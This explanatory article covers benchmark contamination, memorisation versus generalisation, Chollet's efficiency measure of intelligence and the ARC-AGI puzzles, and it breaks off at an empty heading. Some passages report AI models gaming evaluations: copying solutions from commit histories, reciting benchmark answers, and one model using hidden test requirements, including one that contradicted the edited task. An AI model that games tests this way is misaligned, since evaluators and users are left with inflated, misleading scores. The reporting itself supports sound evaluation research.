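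They then recalculated the scores with every recovered item marked wrong. ERNIE's average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which took it from first to last among the four models. This overcorrects, because ERNIE could presumably have solved some of those items without having seen them. If the researchers caught every leak, its true average lies between the two figures. The other three models' averages are between 75 and about 80, with or without the correction, so these benchmarks can't show whether ERNIE is the best or the worst of the four.

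The strict matching rule probably missed some leaks. HumanEval+ uses the same problems as HumanEval, with more thorough tests and revised reference solutions, and researchers recovered only 6% of it from ERNIE. The model's training data almost certainly included most of the problems, but the rule requires the right version of the answer.

Including a few copies of a benchmark in a model's training data can raise its score a lot. In an experiment in *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), a model trained on 15,000 clean examples averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks. The same starting model averaged 53.3% when trained on 10,000 clean examples and three copies of the benchmarks, and 61.2% when trained on 1.2 million clean examples. Fewer than 4,000 leaked examples therefore raised the average by more than half as much as an 80-fold increase in clean data.

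Leading models also show signs of familiarity with public tests. *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models* (2026) tested whether Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 could guess missing parts of test questions. All three guessed correctly much more often on existing benchmarks than on newly generated ones. This result doesn't measure how many points the familiarity adds to their scores.

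OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommends that test makers password-protect their files and add a canary string, a unique marker that lets developers find the file and filter it out. Neither measure helps once someone has paraphrased the questions.

### Soft contamination

Soft contamination occurs when training data contains tasks equivalent in meaning to a test's tasks. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) chose the 7-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3 to find out how common this is, because its training data is public.

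They used a language model to convert all of Olmo 3's post-training data and a random 1% of its pretraining data into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar meanings. For each test item, they retrieved the closest matches and used another language model to judge whether any was a semantic duplicate, meaning a task that, once learned, is enough to solve the test item. For example, one task in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, is to write a function that turns a nested list into a flat one. The training data contained a function that does the same job with different names and a different method.

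Every MBPP exercise had at least one semantic duplicate, and so did 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a site for programming contests. Spiesberger and colleagues reproduced the standard filters that OpenAI, Anthropic and the Olmo team had published, and added several others. Together, the filters removed only 11% of the CodeForces duplicates and less than 1% of the MBPP ones. They also found exact copies of about half the test items of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles, in Olmo 3's post-training data. The Olmo team has since corrected this.

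Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the judging model missed some real duplicates and checking more matches would very likely find others. The CodeForces figure may not be a lower bound, because they checked at least 100 candidates per problem, giving the judging model many chances to err. If it wrongly accepted just 1% of non-duplicates, 63% of problems would have at least one false match among 100 candidates. On pairs that people had labeled, it wrongly accepted up to 5.5%. A stronger model then rechecked the accepted pairs, which must have removed many errors, but even a few remaining ones could inflate the 76%. The MBPP result is safer because about 40% of the closest matches were duplicates, far too many to be explained by the judging model's errors.

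To measure the effect on scores, Spiesberger and colleagues split three tests in half and trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, with worked solutions written by Claude Opus 4.5. They then tested it on the original items from both halves and on a related test. MuSR, the third of the split tests, consists of stories that take several steps of reasoning to solve. Both halves of a test contain the same kind of task, so only the instances in the unseen half are new.

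| Test | Score before training | After exact copies (seen / unseen half) | After reworded copies (seen / unseen half) | Related test, before and after reworded copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | 66% | 88% / 87% | 86–88% / 86–88% | 28%, then 28–30% |
| ZebraLogic | 37% | 48% / 43% | 28–39% / 28–37% | 50%, then 49–51% |
| MBPP | 46% | 63% / 49% | 55% / 54% | 55%, then 67% |

Training Olmo 3 on half of the MuSR test raised its score by about 20 points on both halves, so it had evidently learned how MuSR problems work and hadn't just memorized answers. When Spiesberger and colleagues trained it on texts that had similar embeddings but were not duplicates, its score barely changed. Some of the gain may have come from imitating Claude's reasoning, since a better teacher model led to further gains. On ZebraLogic, training on reworded copies didn't help, and the most heavily altered copies lowered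 the score.

Spiesberger and colleagues call a gain "shallow" if it extends to the rest of the same test but not to related tests. The evidence that gains do not extend to related tests is weak. The related test for MuSR was so hard that Olmo 3 scored close to random guessing both before and after. The related test for ZebraLogic consisted of science questions, which there is little reason to expect logic puzzles to help with. The only well-matched pair was MBPP and HumanEval, which both consist of short programming problems, and the gain did carry over between them. Spiesberger and colleagues acknowledge that their flat control scores are only weak evidence against transfer.

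They also tested a more realistic rate of duplication. From the MBPP results, they estimated that about 4 in 10,000 training examples are duplicates of any given test item, so they mixed MuSR duplicates into ordinary training data at that rate for each item in one half of the test. After ten passes through the data, Olmo 3 and two Qwen models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the half without duplicates than the same models trained on clean data. Part of Olmo 3's gap arose because the version trained on clean data got worse during training. Also, because all 125 items in the first half had duplicates, one training example in 20 was a MuSR problem, which is a large share for a single test.

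They conclude that soft contamination confounds benchmark gains but doesn't make them illusory, which seems right for these tests. They also suspect that it explains part of the general rise in reasoning scores, but they haven't shown this. Their models have only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and outsiders can't search the leading companies' training data. That data may well contain more duplicates, because developers now deliberately generate reworded text to train on.

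Filtering training data by meaning might help, but a filter strict enough to remove every task equivalent to a test item would also remove a lot of useful material, such as examples of flattening a list, which a language model should learn to do. Spiesberger and colleagues suggest that developers report, alongside each benchmark, a related control test on which the model scores well above chance. A gain on the benchmark without a gain on the control would suggest shallow generalization.

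### Targeted training

Developers can prepare a model for a test by writing or generating thousands of tasks with the same format and kind of solution, without using any of the test's own items. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* calls this "benchmaxxing".

Training a model on the kinds of task in a benchmark can be legitimate learning. A medical student who works through past exam papers learns medicine, and a model trained on thousands of software bugs gets better at fixing bugs. But a benchmark is supposed to be a sample of a wider range of work, and training on the sampled tasks can make it unrepresentative. Suppose programming work consists of ten equally common kinds of task, a model succeeds at 40% of each, and a benchmark covers two of them. The developer trains the model on those two kinds until it succeeds at 90%. The benchmark score rises by 50 percentage points, but success across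 all programming work rises by only 10, from 40% to 50%. The model has improved without any cheating, but the benchmark exaggerates the improvement fivefold. A held-out test with the same two kinds of task would exaggerate it just as much.

One way to detect this is to change the tasks in ways that practice wouldn't have covered. DeepSWE is a coding benchmark of 113 tasks written from scratch. According to *Epoch AI*, their solutions were never added to the public software projects involved, which limits contamination. Another benchmark, MaxxBench, uses 89 of these tasks with changed requirements or starting code, and with tests updated to match. When *Benchleaking* ran both versions, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro fell from 83.8% to 68.0%.

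If the changes made the tasks harder, a model with no special preparation would have lost points too. The drops are therefore best read as upper limits on how many points models gained from familiarity with the original tasks.

Kimi-K3.1-Pro also seems to have information that targeted practice alone would be unlikely to teach it. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test for agents, asks for a harmony in the style of a Bach chorale without specifying vocal ranges. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave all four ranges that the hidden tests check. It could have guessed typical ranges from music textbooks, so this example is weak evidence by itself. But in ordinary attempts, an automatic judge found hidden requirements stated in the model's output on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor, Kimi-K3. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported this behavior, found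 that the model kept following a hidden requirement even after they edited the task to contradict it, which is hard to explain as a guess based on the task.

### Faulty tasks

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy tests that it can't see. OpenAI audited the 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138.

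Most of these faults push scores down. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that weren't in the description. For example, one test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features beyond those described. One such problem came from a code change that fixed three bugs. Its description covered only one, but the tests checked all three.

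The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 found hard, and amounts to 82 problems, or about 16% of the benchmark. If those 82 were impossible and all the others sound, no model could score more than about 84% by ability alone. The best score was already close to that limit, having risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before the audit.

Near a benchmark's limit, contamination can raise scores by helping models pass faulty problems. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not clearly ask for, but GPT-5.2 recalled that the software had gained such a parameter in about version 4.1. An equally good programmer who hadn't read the release notes would probably have failed. OpenAI also used GPT-5 to question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all of them recited details of some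 problems or their solutions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

Leading models' scores on the 731 public tasks in SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of those tasks. AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 27.4% of them broken, while human engineers judged 34.1% broken. OpenAI estimated the true figure at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark.

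The best model scored 80.3% on a test in which 30% of the tasks are broken. Solving every sound task would earn only 70%, so the model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes, but the engineers put only 9.4% of the benchmark in that category. On the engineers' figures, a model that passed every sound task and every weakly tested one would score about 75%. The remaining five points or more must come from tasks with unfair or misleading requirements, whose answers the model guessed, remembered or found somewhere. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models were copying solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

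Repairing the tasks would remove the unfair obstacles, but would require paying experts to check each task. Faults matter less when comparing two models if they affect both equally. The SWE-bench results suggest that they often don't, because a model trained on the projects' later code has an advantage on the unfair tasks.

### Experiments that separate memory from ability

A twin test is a newly written test that matches an old one in subject and difficulty. If a model scores much higher on the old test, its training data probably included that test or something close to it. This inference is only as good as the match between the tests. A drop from 80% to 70% is weak evidence of such exposure if people would also find the new test harder.

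Changing only the numbers in a problem seems to avoid this difficulty. In 2024, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school mathematics problems from GSM8K and made 50 variants of each with different names and numbers. Accuracy fell in the 25 models they tested, and they suggested that the models weren't really reasoning. They found that adding a single clause could cut accuracy by up to 65%. Another 2024 study found drops of over 30% when the facts in a problem came in a different order.

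Later testing has weakened the evidence from changed numbers. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, re-tested 20 of the original models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new problems also contained larger numbers, which made the arithmetic harder and explained some of the remaining effect. These results undermine the claim that the drops showed a general inability to reason. They don't show that the models were free of contamination, because with only 100 original problems, a real drop of a few points could go unnoticed.

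Newer experiments give mixed results. *VeRA* (2026) tested 16 models on versions of four sets of mathematics problems with new numbers. On one of the sets, accuracy fell by only about 1.2 points on average, after adjusting for problems that could not be varied. Rewording has a clearer effect. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports lower accuracy on GSM8K problems with changed meanings, in a group of models that included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5. The biggest drops came from combining several kinds of change. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) changes the same 100 problems as the 2024 study by increasing amounts. Stronger models coped with most changes of format and wording, but models still did badly on questions with impossible premises, where they should say that there is no answer.

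Another approach is to use tasks that didn't exist when developers trained the model. Mathematics competitions publish new problems every year, so a model finished in 2024 can't have been trained on the 2025 problems. In an invented example, such a model scores 80% on the 2023 problems and 65% on the 2025 ones. It may have memorized the older answers, or the newer problems may be harder. A 2022 model, trained on neither set, helps to distinguish these explanations. If it scores 60% and 55%, the newer problems seem to be about 5 points harder, which leaves about 10 points for memorization. This subtraction is only a rough guide when the models differ a lot in ability. The newer problems could also resemble old ones, so this method detects exact copies better than soft contamination or targeted practice.

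*Benchmark Factory* (2026) measures progress more usefully, by testing whether a newer model is still ahead on new benchmarks. It fixed the rules of five new benchmarks and then drew 552 tasks for them. GPT-5.5 passed 65.8% of the tasks and its predecessor GPT-5.4 passed 60.5%, a difference of 5.3 points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 8.9). The models may have seen some of the individual tasks before, but OpenAI could not have prepared for benchmarks that did not yet exist. At least some of the improvement between the two models therefore extends beyond the familiar tests. However, without one of the five groups of tasks, the difference shrinks to 3.4 points and is no longer statistically significant.

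### Whether interpolation is good enough

Spiesberger and colleagues raise an objection to their own work. A model that only interpolates handles new cases by combining what it learned from similar ones. If developers can put examples of nearly every common task into the training data, such a model may be good enough for most practical purposes. They accept this point, but reply that developers should then say openly that training and test tasks overlap. They add that even perfect interpolation may not fully replace the ability to handle unfamiliar cases.

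Some of the results above support the objection. Practice on reworded MBPP exercises made Olmo 3 better at a different set of programming problems. Both models kept about four fifths of their original scores after the changes to DeepSWE's tasks. Someone who wants working code has little reason to care whether the model produced it by interpolation. Under the definition in OpenAI's charter, such gains count as progress toward AGI if the training covers enough valuable work.

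That condition also weakens the objection as a defense of benchmark scores. Broad interpolation is useful because it covers the work that people want done, but a score inflated by practice on two kinds of task out of ten is little evidence of ability on the other eight. Showing that the coverage is broad requires a test on a fair sample of that work, which a contaminated or heavily targeted benchmark no longer provides.

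Rare cases can also have a disproportionate effect. If a project has 20 familiar steps that must all succeed, a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes the project about 82% of the time. If one of those steps is instead unfamiliar and the model succeeds at it only half the time, the completion rate falls to about 41%, although 95% of the steps are still familiar. A person who notices the unfamiliar step and takes over can prevent most of that loss. A model that recognized the step and asked for help would do nearly as well, but the failures on questions with impossible premises suggest that models can't yet be relied on to notice.

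## Intelligence measured as efficiency in learning new tasks

A model that gets stuck on the one unfamiliar step of a project is much less of a problem if it can learn that step from an example or two. Chollet thinks intelligence is this ability to learn, and that we can't measure it without knowing how much preparation the system had.

Chollet's argument uses a simple learner that stores every situation it encounters along with the right action. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar old one. With unlimited practice data, this learner could master any video game. But practice would never make it better at handling situations unlike those it had stored, because practice doesn't change how it judges similarity. An engineer can also write skill directly into a program, without any practice. Chollet considers such a program no more intelligent than the paper on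 which someone writes a proof.

"On the Measure of Intelligence" gives a real example, OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2. It trained on 45,000 years' worth of play and beat top human players, but only in a version restricted to 16 of the game's more than 100 characters. When OpenAI let the public play against it, non-champions found reliable ways to beat it within days.

To compare how well two systems learn, we have to give them tasks that their preparation didn't cover, then divide the skill each one gains by the knowledge and experience it used to gain it.

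### Levels of generalization and the developer's knowledge

Chollet's scale of generalization runs from new examples of a familiar task (local) through a wide category of related tasks (broad) to entirely new tasks (extreme). The lowest level is no generalization at all, as in a program that plays tic-tac-toe by checking every possible continuation, because its author has already accounted for every position. The scale could be extended to a system that can handle any task in the universe, but Chollet doesn't think this is a sensible goal. Even people are specialists by that standard, since they are good at finding a short route through a handful of points but worse at finding the longest route than one of the simplest rules a computer could follow. By "general" he means general across the tasks that people face.

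Whether a task is new depends on whose knowledge we count. Suppose a developer studies a hundred puzzles in which the answer is a mirror image and then writes a program that reflects shapes. Chollet's system-centric generalization counts only what the program itself has encountered, so every puzzle is new to it and it generalizes perfectly. But the developer noticed the pattern, and the program could not solve a puzzle that required counting. Developer-aware generalization counts the developer's knowledge as part of the system, so a task is new only if it is new to both the program and the developer.

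### The formula

Chollet's formula measures knowledge in bits of program. The algorithmic complexity of a string, $H(s)$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity because a short loop can print them. The relative complexity $H(s \mid r)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $s$ when it can read $r$ for free, so it is small if $r$ already contains most of $s$. In slightly simplified notation, the intelligence of a system is:

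$$I = \underset{T \in \text{scope}}{\text{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T \sum_{C} p_C\,\frac{G_{T,C}}{P_T + E_{T,C}}\right]$$

The scope is the set of tasks $T$ on which we judge the system. The threshold $\theta_T$ is the skill level at which we count a task as solved, and the task value $\omega_T$ is how much we care about solving it. Chollet acknowledges that these values are subjective. Anyone who wants to measure human-like intelligence would give no value to tasks that people never face.

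A curriculum $C$ is everything the system goes through while learning a task, including the situations it meets, its responses and the feedback. The sum covers only the curricula that get the system to the threshold, each weighted by its probability $p_C$. A system that reaches the threshold only half the time therefore gets about half the score it otherwise would, and a better teacher can raise a system's measured intelligence.

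The other three parts compare what the system has with $S$, the shortest program that reaches the threshold in the test. Priors, $P$, are the share of $S$ that is already in the system before it starts learning, which we can write as $A_0$:

$$P_T = \frac{H(S) - H(S \mid A_0)}{H(S)}$$

Knowledge that doesn't help with the task barely lowers the system's score. Experience, $E$, works in a similar way. It is the sum, over all the steps of learning, of how much the new data could reduce what the system still lacks, divided by $H(S)$. If a fast learner gets everything it needs from the first ten steps of a curriculum, another 90 steps of repetition add nothing to its experience, whereas all 100 steps count for a slow learner that needs them.

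Generalization difficulty, $G$, is the share of $S$ that is still missing when you have both the initial system and $R$, the shortest program that gets a perfect score on the training situations:

$$G_{T,C} = \frac{H(S \mid R, A_0)}{H(S)}$$

(Chollet's wording describes this as the share that $R$ explains, but his equation gives the share it leaves unexplained.) If $R$ also passes the test, the difficulty is zero, and so is the task's contribution to intelligence. One of his examples has two labeled points on a line, "false" at −0.75 and "true" at 0.15. One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if above zero", but this rule fails on a third point, at −0.1, which is labeled "true". A longer program that stored the first two points and copied the label of the nearer one would have got it right.

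### Two systems with the same score

Suppose, with invented numbers, that systems A and B get the same score on a grid puzzle, A after three demonstrations and B after a thousand practice tasks. The shortest good solution is 100 bits long, and both systems start with 20 of those bits. The three demonstrations contain the other 80, and A learns them all. B learns so little at a time that its practice tasks present 980 bits in total, mostly the same information repeated. The task value and threshold are both 1, and both systems always reach the threshold.

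| | Bits at the start | Bits offered during learning | Priors + experience | Generalization difficulty | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 80 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B, if practice counts as experience | 20 | 980 | 10 | 0.4 | 0.04 |
| B, if practice counts as built-in knowledge | 90 | 10 | 1 | at most 0.1 | at most 0.1 |

In the second row, B is a tenth as intelligent as A. Keeping the difficulty at 0.4 favors B, because the simplest program that fits a thousand tasks probably leaves less to work out than the simplest one that fits three demonstrations.

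The last row describes the same B if its developer finished the practice before measurement began. B now starts with 90 of the 100 bits and learns the rest from a few demonstrations. Its priors and experience add up to 1, just like A's, so the denominator no longer lowers its score relative to A's. Only the numerator does, because at most 10 bits can be missing. B's score can now be as high as a quarter of A's, although its practice and skill are the same as before. The measure therefore depends on when measurement starts, which matters a great deal for models that do most of their learning before release.

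Developers can easily get as much practice as B had. The puzzles in Chollet's benchmark, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), usually come with three to five demonstrations each. *ARC-GEN* (Moffitt, 2025) describes a program that generates new examples of all 400 public training puzzles. Moffitt used it to produce 100,000 examples, about 250 per puzzle, to catch contestants in a programming competition who had written the answers into their code. Training on such examples would make a system better at those 400 puzzles, so a fair test has to use different ones.

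### Substitutes for what nobody can compute

No general method can compute algorithmic complexity, so nobody can calculate a real system's priors, experience or generalization difficulty exactly. We can measure its skill by running it, and we choose the scope, values and thresholds.

Chollet advises comparing only systems that have similar priors, can learn the same tasks and reach the same level of skill. The more intelligent system is then the one that needs less experience. The result can still depend on the level of skill chosen. If one system reaches 80% after 5 examples and 95% after 500, while another reaches 80% after 20 and 95% after 100, the first is more efficient at reaching 80% and the second at reaching 95%.

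ARC controls experience by giving only a few demonstrations of each puzzle. People wrote most of the puzzles by hand, because a developer who worked out the rules of a puzzle-generating program could produce unlimited practice material. Chollet kept 200 of the original 1,000 puzzles private so that they would be new to developers. He had no measure of generalization difficulty in 2019 but planned to estimate it from how well people did on each puzzle.

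To control priors, he tried to use only knowledge that people have from birth or acquire very early. He took the list from core knowledge theory, which ARC Prize credits to the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. According to this theory, people start with four sets of assumptions:

- Objects hold together, persist over time and affect each other only by contact.
- Some objects are agents, which have goals and pursue them efficiently.
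- Small quantities can be compared, added and subtracted.
- Space has distances, directions, and insides and outsides.

An ARC puzzle might require moving a shape until it touches another, or counting which shape appears most often, but it can't require reading a word or knowing what an arrow means. ARC Prize points out that a test in English would disadvantage people who don't know English and AI systems that haven't trained on much text. Chollet admits that psychologists haven't settled exactly what people know at birth, and that ARC may not capture it well.

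With these substitutes, an ARC score is the share of puzzles that a system solves when it gets little experience of each, rather than the ratio in Chollet's definition. Chollet suggested a format closer to that definition, in which the system keeps asking for new examples and receiving feedback until it reliably answers correctly. Its score is the amount of feedback it needed.

### Universal intelligence

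Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, had already used algorithmic complexity to define intelligence, but with a very different result. For them, intelligence is an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward, such as a game or a maze. Their measure adds up the agent's performance in every environment that a computer could simulate, subject to a cap on total reward:

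$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_\mu^\pi$$

Here $V_\mu^\pi$ is the expected total reward of agent $\pi$ in environment $\mu$, which can't exceed 1, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest description of the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so one with a 10-bit description counts as much as 1,024 with 20-bit descriptions.

There are infinitely many environments, so they must be weighted somehow. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that we should prefer the simplest explanation that fits the data. Most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits equally well and gives 58. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents that guess as people do. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to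 good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for this weighting.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, has very low universal intelligence because it can only play chess. Legg and Hutter argue that it would score lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have brought reward after each observation. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer could run. It considers every computable environment and always chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

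Legg and Hutter's measure rewards learning quickly from data, since an agent that takes a long time to understand an environment may miss rewards in the meantime. But it doesn't penalize built-in knowledge, so an agent with a huge table of the right actions for every situation would score at least as well as one that had to work them out. Legg and Hutter accept this because they care only about how well the agent performs. Under Chollet's formula, the agent with the table would score zero, since its priors would already contain every solution and the generalization difficulty would be zero.

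The two measures also treat simple patterns in nearly opposite ways. Universal intelligence gives the most weight to finding them, while in Chollet's formula a task contributes nothing if the simplest rule that fits the examples is also the right one. That seems odd, because many people would call working out a simple rule from three examples solving a puzzle. Moffitt notes that the patterns in most ARC puzzles tend to be simple, and that a solver based on compression has shown potential without any pretraining. Taken literally, the formula may give little credit for some of the puzzles Chollet designed to go with it.

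Chollet objects mainly to the scope of universal intelligence. He doubts that a single absolute scale makes sense and wants to measure AI on tasks that matter to people. Legg and Hutter find it hard to know how well a person would do in complex environments, and wonder whether some learning algorithms might do nearly as well. A scale can't be used to judge how near a machine is to the human level if nobody knows where people fall on it.

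Universal intelligence isn't computable either. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that building a practical test from it is not straightforward. One approach is to generate random programs, treat each as an environment and measure how well the agent performs. The ranking of two agents can also depend on the computer language used to measure description length, though Legg and Hutter expect this to matter little for very capable agents.

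### Objections to efficiency as the measure

A language model has already trained on much of what people have written when it is given a new task, and it is hard to measure how much experience that is. In principle, only the experience that helps with the task counts. To measure it, we would need to know the shortest solution to the task and how much of that solution the training had supplied, and we can't compute either. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, compares six definitions of intelligence and says their key words should mean the same thing for people and machines. He gives "memory" as an example of a word whose meaning differs between the two, and "experience" seems to have the same problem.

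Chollet accepts that it is generally impractical to quantify prior knowledge in full, so he uses tasks on which extra knowledge shouldn't help. A model trained on every book about chess has no obvious advantage on a puzzle about colored squares whose rule is new. This works only if the training data contains nothing much like the test, and Moffitt warns that contamination becomes more likely as ARC-style tasks grow more popular. Chollet's original rule, which was stricter than later practice, was that AI systems with more built-in knowledge than the test assumes should not take it. That would rule out language models if we count pretraining as built-in knowledge. We can still compare two models that share the same pretraining by counting how many examples each needs to learn a new task, but this won't show how either compares with a person.

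If we count a model's pretraining against it, it seems unfair not to count what people inherit from hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Chollet replies that evolution can write very little into our genes, and only about things that stay the same for a very long time. People share most of their core knowledge with other primates, so it can't include much that is specific to modern tasks. A test that assumes only this knowledge lets the machine start with the same knowledge as people.

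That is a good answer for knowledge about the world, but people also inherit ways of learning. Chollet doesn't want to count these against a learner, because he regards them as intelligence itself. But a developer could likewise argue that pretraining mostly gives a model better ways of learning. Chollet concedes that the boundary between knowledge and ways of learning is subjective. Our inborn ability to find our way around, for example, could count as knowledge of space or as a way of learning about it. His formula doesn't separate the two, since it includes anything in the initial system that helps produce the solution.

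Many users of AI would say that how efficiently a system learns doesn't matter to them as long as it does the job. *On the Definition of Intelligence* (2025) gives this view a theoretical basis. It counts a language model as intelligent in a field if the model consistently gives correct answers there, even if its parameters are fixed and it can't learn anything. It treats the efficiency with which a system acquires its abilities as a separate dimension. Legg and Hutter, who leave computing resources out of their definition, say that a rat with human-level abilities wouldn't be more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. But they also say that solving a hard problem immediately is a matter of experience rather than intelligence, which is close to Chollet's view.

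Chollet agrees that skill is the right measure when the task is exactly what we want and won't change. A company that needs a million copies of the same form filled in can judge a system by skill alone. If the form changes every month, a system that needs a thousand new examples each time may be useless, even if it scores higher on the current version. Learning efficiency then matters to the user too, and how much it matters depends on the work. Chollet doesn't claim that his definition is the only valid one.

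The remaining objection is that any finite test of novelty contains only particular kinds of task, and a system might be good at learning those and no others. Aguilera Briones sees a risk that the efficiency definition becomes so closely tied to one class of abstract puzzle that it measures aptitude for those puzzles instead of general intelligence. He thinks the best argument for the definition is that it detects a weakness that top scores on familiar tasks can hide.

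Legg and Hutter answer this kind of objection by comparing it to the problem of testing for randomness. A truly random sequence has no pattern of any kind, but we can test for only some patterns, so someone could construct a regular sequence that passes all our tests. They conclude that we should look for better tests rather than change the definition of randomness. By the same reasoning, the narrowness of ARC is no argument against Chollet's definition, but it does limit what anyone can conclude from a high score. Chollet proposed widening the range of tests by measuring how quickly a system trained on one game learns unpublished variants with different rules. He also admitted that he had not established whether ARC scores predict success at anything else. He called his hopes for the benchmark highly speculative and compared them to the hope in the 1970s that progress in chess would lead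 to broad cognitive abilities.

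## Unseen puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2

In 2019 Chollet published the puzzles that ARC Prize now calls ARC-AGI-1, and AI systems did badly on them for about five years. The best models now solve almost all of them. ARC Prize released a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, in early 2025, and by mid-2026 the best models had passed 90% on that too.

### One puzzle from demonstrations to answer

Here is an invented puzzle in the same format. Each digit stands for a color, and 0 is the empty background.

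```
Demonstration 1           Demonstration 2           Test
input       output        input       output        input       output
1 1 0 0 0   3 3 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 4   0 0 0 0 0     0 1 1 0 0   ? ? ? ? ?
1 0 0 0 0   3 0 0 0 0     1 1 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 8   ? ? ? ? ?
0 0 0 1 0   0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     0 0 0 0 0   ? ? ? ? ?
0 0 0 1 0   0 0 0 0 0     0 0 1 1 0   0 0 4 4 0     0 1 1 1 0   ? ? ? ? ?
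3 0 0 0 0   0 0 0 0 0     0 0 1 1 0   0 0 4 4 0     0 0 0 0 0   ? ? ? ? ?
```

In the first demonstration, the three-cell shape made of 1s turns into 3s and everything else disappears. At least two rules fit: keep the topmost shape made of 1s, or keep the largest. In the second demonstration, the topmost shape disappears and the larger square stays, so the first rule is wrong. The new color comes from the one odd cell, which is a 3 in the first demonstration and a 4 in the second. In the test, the largest shape is the bar in the fourth row and the odd cell is an 8, so the answer has 0 8 8 8 0 in the fourth row and zeros everywhere else.

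Real puzzles have at least two demonstrations, typically three, and grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, according to Chollet, Knoop and colleagues in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026). The solver gets two attempts at each test input and must get every cell right. For ARC-AGI-2, Case and Danger write in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, ARC Prize removed the puzzles that brute-force search could solve and calibrated the rest on people. It also usually combined two or more rules in one puzzle, as the invented one combines size and color.

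Every puzzle has a different rule, so a hidden puzzle is more than a new instance of a public one. But a system that has practiced on the public puzzles is already familiar with the kind of task and the concepts involved. Vakde says in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* that every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles also occurs in the training puzzles.

### Hidden sets, human solvers and costs

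ARC-AGI-2 has 1,000 public training puzzles and three evaluation sets of 120 puzzles each, according to *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026). Anyone can download the public evaluation set with its answers. ARC Prize doesn't publish the semi-private set but does send it to commercial models, which creates some risk of leaks. It never sends the private set to outside systems. Contestants hand over their whole system, which runs on four Nvidia L4 graphics processors without internet access. The system has 12 hours to solve the semi-private and private puzzles together, an average of three minutes per puzzle.

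Standings during the contest are based on the semi-private set, but the private set decides the winners (ARC Prize, *ARC-AGI-2 Competition*, 2026). The separate set matters because entrants can try many times and keep their luckiest result. Nguyen and Trinh report 189 runs on the semi-private puzzles in *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026). Five runs of one of their systems averaged 33.06%, and the best scored 34.86%.

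Two people tried the private puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and scored 97% and 98%, and together they solved every puzzle. For ARC-AGI-2, ARC Prize recruited members of the public, had two to ten of them attempt each puzzle, and made sure that at least two people had solved each puzzle in the final set. People can evidently solve these puzzles without training, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily score 100%, because a puzzle that eight out of ten people failed could still qualify. A model that scores 90% may already do better than the average tester.

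ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* plots every score against the cost per puzzle, because ARC Prize regards efficiency as part of intelligence. With an unlimited budget, a program could try every possible rule until one fitted, which would take no intelligence. But cost is only a rough substitute for the priors and experience in Chollet's formula, because it covers the computation used on the puzzle and not the earlier training.

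### The record from 2024 to 2026

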